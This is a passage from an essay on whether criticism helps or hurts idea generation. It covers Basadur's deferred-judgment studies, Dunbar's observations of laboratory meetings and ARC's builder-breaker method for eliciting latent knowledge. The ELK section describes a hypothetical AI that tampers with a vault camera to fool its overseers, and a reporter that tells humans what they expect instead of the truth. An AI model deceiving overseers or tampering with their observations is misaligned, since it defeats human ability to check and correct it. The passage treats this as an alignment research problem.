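Most of Basadur's later field experiments measured only attitudes. In 1986, for example, he and two colleagues trained 65 manufacturing engineers while another 47 waited their turn. The training made engineers more favourable to divergent thinking (producing many different ideas). The results were consistent when whole work groups trained together, but mixed when the participants came from different locations. People who have just taken a course know which attitudes the trainer hopes to see, so such results are weak evidence about the quality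 of their later ideas.

In 2000, Basadur, Runco and Vega published a study of a different group, 112 managers at an international consumer goods company. The managers learned Basadur's method and applied it to problems from their own jobs. On his company's website, Basadur writes that avoiding premature evaluation was the key to big improvements in both producing and evaluating ideas. He doesn't mention a comparison group of untrained managers. The paper's title refers to a "causal process model", which suggests that the conclusion comes from a statistical analysis of how the managers' skills, attitudes and behaviour were related. If so, managers who deferred judgment may have had better ideas for some other reason, such as being more interested in the course.

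Basadur sells training in deferred judgment, so he has a financial interest in these results. On his website, he compares judging ideas immediately to driving with one foot on the accelerator and the other on the brake, and recommends spending the first half of a meeting generating ideas and the second half discussing and evaluating them. None of his experiments compared this split with any other.

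Basadur and Thompson (1986) used real managerial and technical problems to test a related claim, that people should keep producing ideas after the obvious ones. They found that the idea people liked best was more likely to come after the first third of the list than during it. That is weak evidence that later ideas are better, because the best idea would come after the first third two times out of three even if it were equally likely to appear anywhere in the list. The best idea was also not especially likely to be in the last third. Still, a group that stops early, because of criticism or for any other reason, will usually miss its best idea.

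Research may also need a different balance of ideas and evaluation from other work. Basadur's *Innovative Research Creative and Cognitive Problem Solving 1992* summarizes preliminary data from 622 people, in which those doing research had a higher ratio of producing ideas to evaluating them than those in manufacturing. The data show how people in these jobs tend to work, but they don't test Basadur's claim that such ratios are optimal.

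### Challenges at laboratory meetings

In *How scientists think*, Dunbar describes a year he spent in four leading molecular biology laboratories at an American university. He followed 19 research projects and found that many new ideas arose at the weekly laboratory meeting, where one scientist presented recent results and the others asked questions. He recorded the meetings and interviewed the presenters before and after them.

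At one meeting in a laboratory that studied HIV, a postdoctoral researcher presented five sets of findings and drew eleven general conclusions from them. His colleagues changed or rejected seven:

| What colleagues did | Conclusions |
|---|---|
| Limited the conclusion to fewer cases | 3 |
| Extended it to more cases | 1 |
| Replaced it with another | 2 |
| Discarded it | 1 |

Dunbar reports that colleagues challenged conclusions in this way in all four laboratories. In one of the seven cases in the HIV meeting, they discarded the conclusion without replacing it. In the other six, they left the presenter with a different conclusion, so the challenge also supplied an idea. The count doesn't show whether the new conclusions were more accurate than the old ones.

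At a meeting in another laboratory, questions led to a discovery. A postdoctoral researcher was studying two kinds of immune cell, one that caused disease in the heart and one that caused disease in the joints. He expected to find each kind only in the organ it damaged, but found both kinds in both places. When the director asked how this could happen, the researcher didn't know. The director then asked what the two kinds of cell had in common that let them into the heart. The researcher thought of a colleague's experiment that suggested an answer, and others added to it. When their explanation didn't cover all the results, they tried again. Everyone had previously assumed a single mechanism, but the group eventually proposed that one mechanism lets the cells into an organ and another starts the disease.

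The director's questions exposed a gap in the researcher's explanation, but the director did not judge him or his work. Dunbar asked the researcher over the following nine months how the discovery had come about, and the researcher never mentioned his colleagues' part in the reasoning. Scientists may therefore be unable to report accurately how much criticism helps or hinders them, which is a reason to prefer recordings to surveys.

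Dunbar contrasts these meetings with brainstorming experiments, in which strangers work on arbitrary problems. The scientists shared goals and background knowledge, but each also knew things the others did not. He predicts that such groups will be more creative than individuals when working on real problems. The Sandia experiment did not support his prediction, although counting typed ideas is a poor test of whether a group can explain a strange result.

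Dunbar did not compare these meetings with meetings where colleagues kept quiet. He also chose the laboratories for their success, so he can't say whether scientists in less successful laboratories challenge each other less. And the presenters had worked on their projects for some time before the meeting. Challenges to results a scientist already has may have different effects from challenges to an idea someone has just had.

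Scientists do not give up a hypothesis the first time their own data contradict it. Fugelsang, Stein and colleagues (2004), in *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind*, analysed 12 of the meetings that Dunbar had recorded. Of 417 experimental results, 223 contradicted the scientists' predictions. The scientists at first blamed the experimental method for 196 of these and considered a theoretical explanation for only 27, or 12 per cent. They followed up most of the contradictory results, and when 84 appeared again, they offered theoretical explanations for 51, or 61 per cent. This caution is sensible in a field where experiments often go wrong for trivial reasons, and it gives a new hypothesis some protection.

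### Builders and breakers

Some alignment researchers deliberately subject new proposals to criticism. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the Alignment Research Center's (ARC) search for methods as a game between a builder, who proposes a method, and a breaker, who looks for a case in which it fails.

Their example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. People judge its plans by what a camera is expected to show, so the system might choose a plan that lets the diamond disappear and tampers with the camera. The researchers want to train a part of the system, called the reporter, to answer honestly whether the diamond is still there. They call this problem eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) because the system may know about the tampering even though the camera doesn't show it.

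In each round, the builder proposes a way to train the reporter and the breaker describes a situation in which it might fail. The builder explains what the reporter should do in that situation, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that the training might produce instead. The builder may then argue that the situation is implausible. If the argument succeeds, the breaker has to find another situation. If it fails, the builder needs a new proposal. The report works through several rounds:

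| Builder's proposal | Breaker's counterexample |
|---|---|
| Train the reporter on questions that people can answer with confidence. | The reporter learns to say what a person watching the video would believe. |
| Have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then say what really happened. | The reporter learns to reason as well as possible with human concepts, and misses tampering that no human would understand. |
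| Have AI systems help people learn more, so that they can judge harder cases. | The vault's AI may gain its knowledge at a lower computing cost than people could, even with help. |
| Have people adopt the model of the world that best predicts the videos. | That model may contain nothing that people would recognize as a diamond. |

Each counterexample gives the builder a specific problem to solve, just as the objection that a car park is expensive might prompt a student to suggest a bus. But Christiano and colleagues arranged these rounds to explain their problem to readers, so the sequence doesn't show whether they would have had more or better ideas if they had spent a week listing proposals before looking for counterexamples.

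A single failure is enough to reject a proposal, even if the failure involves an AI system that may never be built. Christiano and colleagues are this strict because they fear that a method that works on today's systems could fail on more capable ones, with no time left to find another. They also think strictness saves effort, because simple imaginary cases are quicker to study than real systems. The molecular biologists could blame a faulty experiment when a result contradicted them, but a builder can only dispute the counterexample.

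ARC also applies criticism much earlier than Osborn advised. The builder usually starts with a rough idea, and the breaker tries to defeat every method that could be based on it. The builder adds details only when this proves difficult. Osborn wanted to protect crude first versions because they might develop into useful ideas, whereas ARC tries to break them early to avoid wasting work on details. The risk is that the breaker rejects a whole family of methods when one of them would have worked. Christiano and colleagues try to limit this risk by letting anyone ask for a precise version of a vague counterexample.

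To win a round, the breaker must argue that the reporter's answer is clearly wrong, that the AI understands the question, and that the AI knows the answer is wrong, so calling a proposal naive is not enough.

### What the method fixes and what newcomers meet

ARC's method settles some of the conditions that psychologists have varied in experiments and leaves others open.

| Condition | In ARC's method | Experiments described so far that varied it |
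|---|---|---|
| Timing | Criticism follows each proposal at once | None gave the same criticism immediately to some people and later to others |
| Target | The proposal | *Conflict and creativity in groups*; Liu and colleagues |
| Names | The authors sign the report, but credit ideas to "the builder" and "the breaker" | Connolly and colleagues |
| Audience | Colleagues first, the public after publication | None compared public with private criticism |
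| Critic's standing | Open, and one person could play both roles | Kim and Kim, for rank |

A newcomer may face harsher conditions than the method requires. On a public forum such as LessWrong, anyone can reply to a proposal, and everyone can read the reply. Even if the newcomer uses a pseudonym, readers still connect a poor idea with that person's next one. The critic may also be a well-known researcher, and in the 1969 experiment by Collaros and Anderson, just believing that the others were more experienced reduced people's output.

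In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, ARC invited newcomers to act as builders. It offered money for training strategies and warned that it had found a counterexample to every strategy it had thought of itself. The critics were therefore experts who had already spent a long time finding counterexamples to similar ideas.

Longterm Wiki's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK)*, last updated in January 2026, reports 197 proposals and $274,000 in prizes awarded. It still judges proposals by ARC's method and states that none has survived it. A language model wrote the summary containing these figures, so they are only a rough guide. If they are about right, a fair number of people submitted proposals despite the prospect of expert criticism, at least when there was money to win. The count doesn't show how many others chose not to submit, or whether people whose proposals failed tried again.

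### Nemeth's experiment on LessWrong and Overcoming Bias

Nemeth's experiment on permission to criticize has also reached readers of LessWrong and of Overcoming Bias, the older blog from which LessWrong grew. The Overcoming Bias post *Ideals Can Conflict* says it is wrong to think that groups are most creative when they avoid criticism. For evidence, it quotes a popular account rather than the study itself, and that account matches Lehrer's article, including his exaggerated figures.

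The post suggests that the usual view has survived such "robust data" because people like to believe that good things go together, so they assume that a kind group must also be a creative one. That may explain many beliefs, but the usual view has not been shown to be wrong. The quoted account combines the robust finding that groups produce fewer ideas than individuals with Nemeth's much weaker evidence against the rule itself.

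In their abstract, Nemeth and colleagues are more restrained than the post. They report that both kinds of instruction were valuable and that debate instructions were "in general" superior. The post doesn't mention that the brainstorming instructions were valuable, although it quotes the finding that brainstorming groups slightly outperformed groups without instructions.

The LessWrong post on criticism in groups relies instead on Nemeth's experiment with coloured slides, which tested dissent rather than criticism. Neither post is about alignment research, and two posts can't show how many researchers in the field share their view. Still, a reader who trusted them could conclude that psychologists had shown that immediate criticism helps a newcomer's ideas. A reader who knew only these posts could also easily miss that Osborn and his critics disagree mainly about when to criticize. Berkun,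 who disputed Lehrer's article, quotes Osborn as writing that judgment must play "an even larger part" than imagination.

### Alignment researchers as participants

None of the experiments described so far used alignment researchers. The scientists at 3M are the closest in occupation, but nobody criticized them. Colleagues did challenge the molecular biologists Dunbar studied, but Dunbar only observed these exchanges and did not vary them.

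A contest like ARC's could be used to run the missing experiment. The organizers could promise every entrant a counterexample and draw lots to decide who receives it within a day and who receives it a month later. Everyone could submit more proposals in the meantime, and judges who did not know when each entrant had received the criticism could rate these later proposals. If all 197 entrants continued, the contest would have about a 94 per cent chance of detecting an effect of *d* = 0.5. Some entrants would surely drop out, which would make the ratings harder to compare. But if more dropped out after early criticism than while waiting for late criticism, the organizers would have measured a loss of participants that a 20-minute laboratory session cannot detect.
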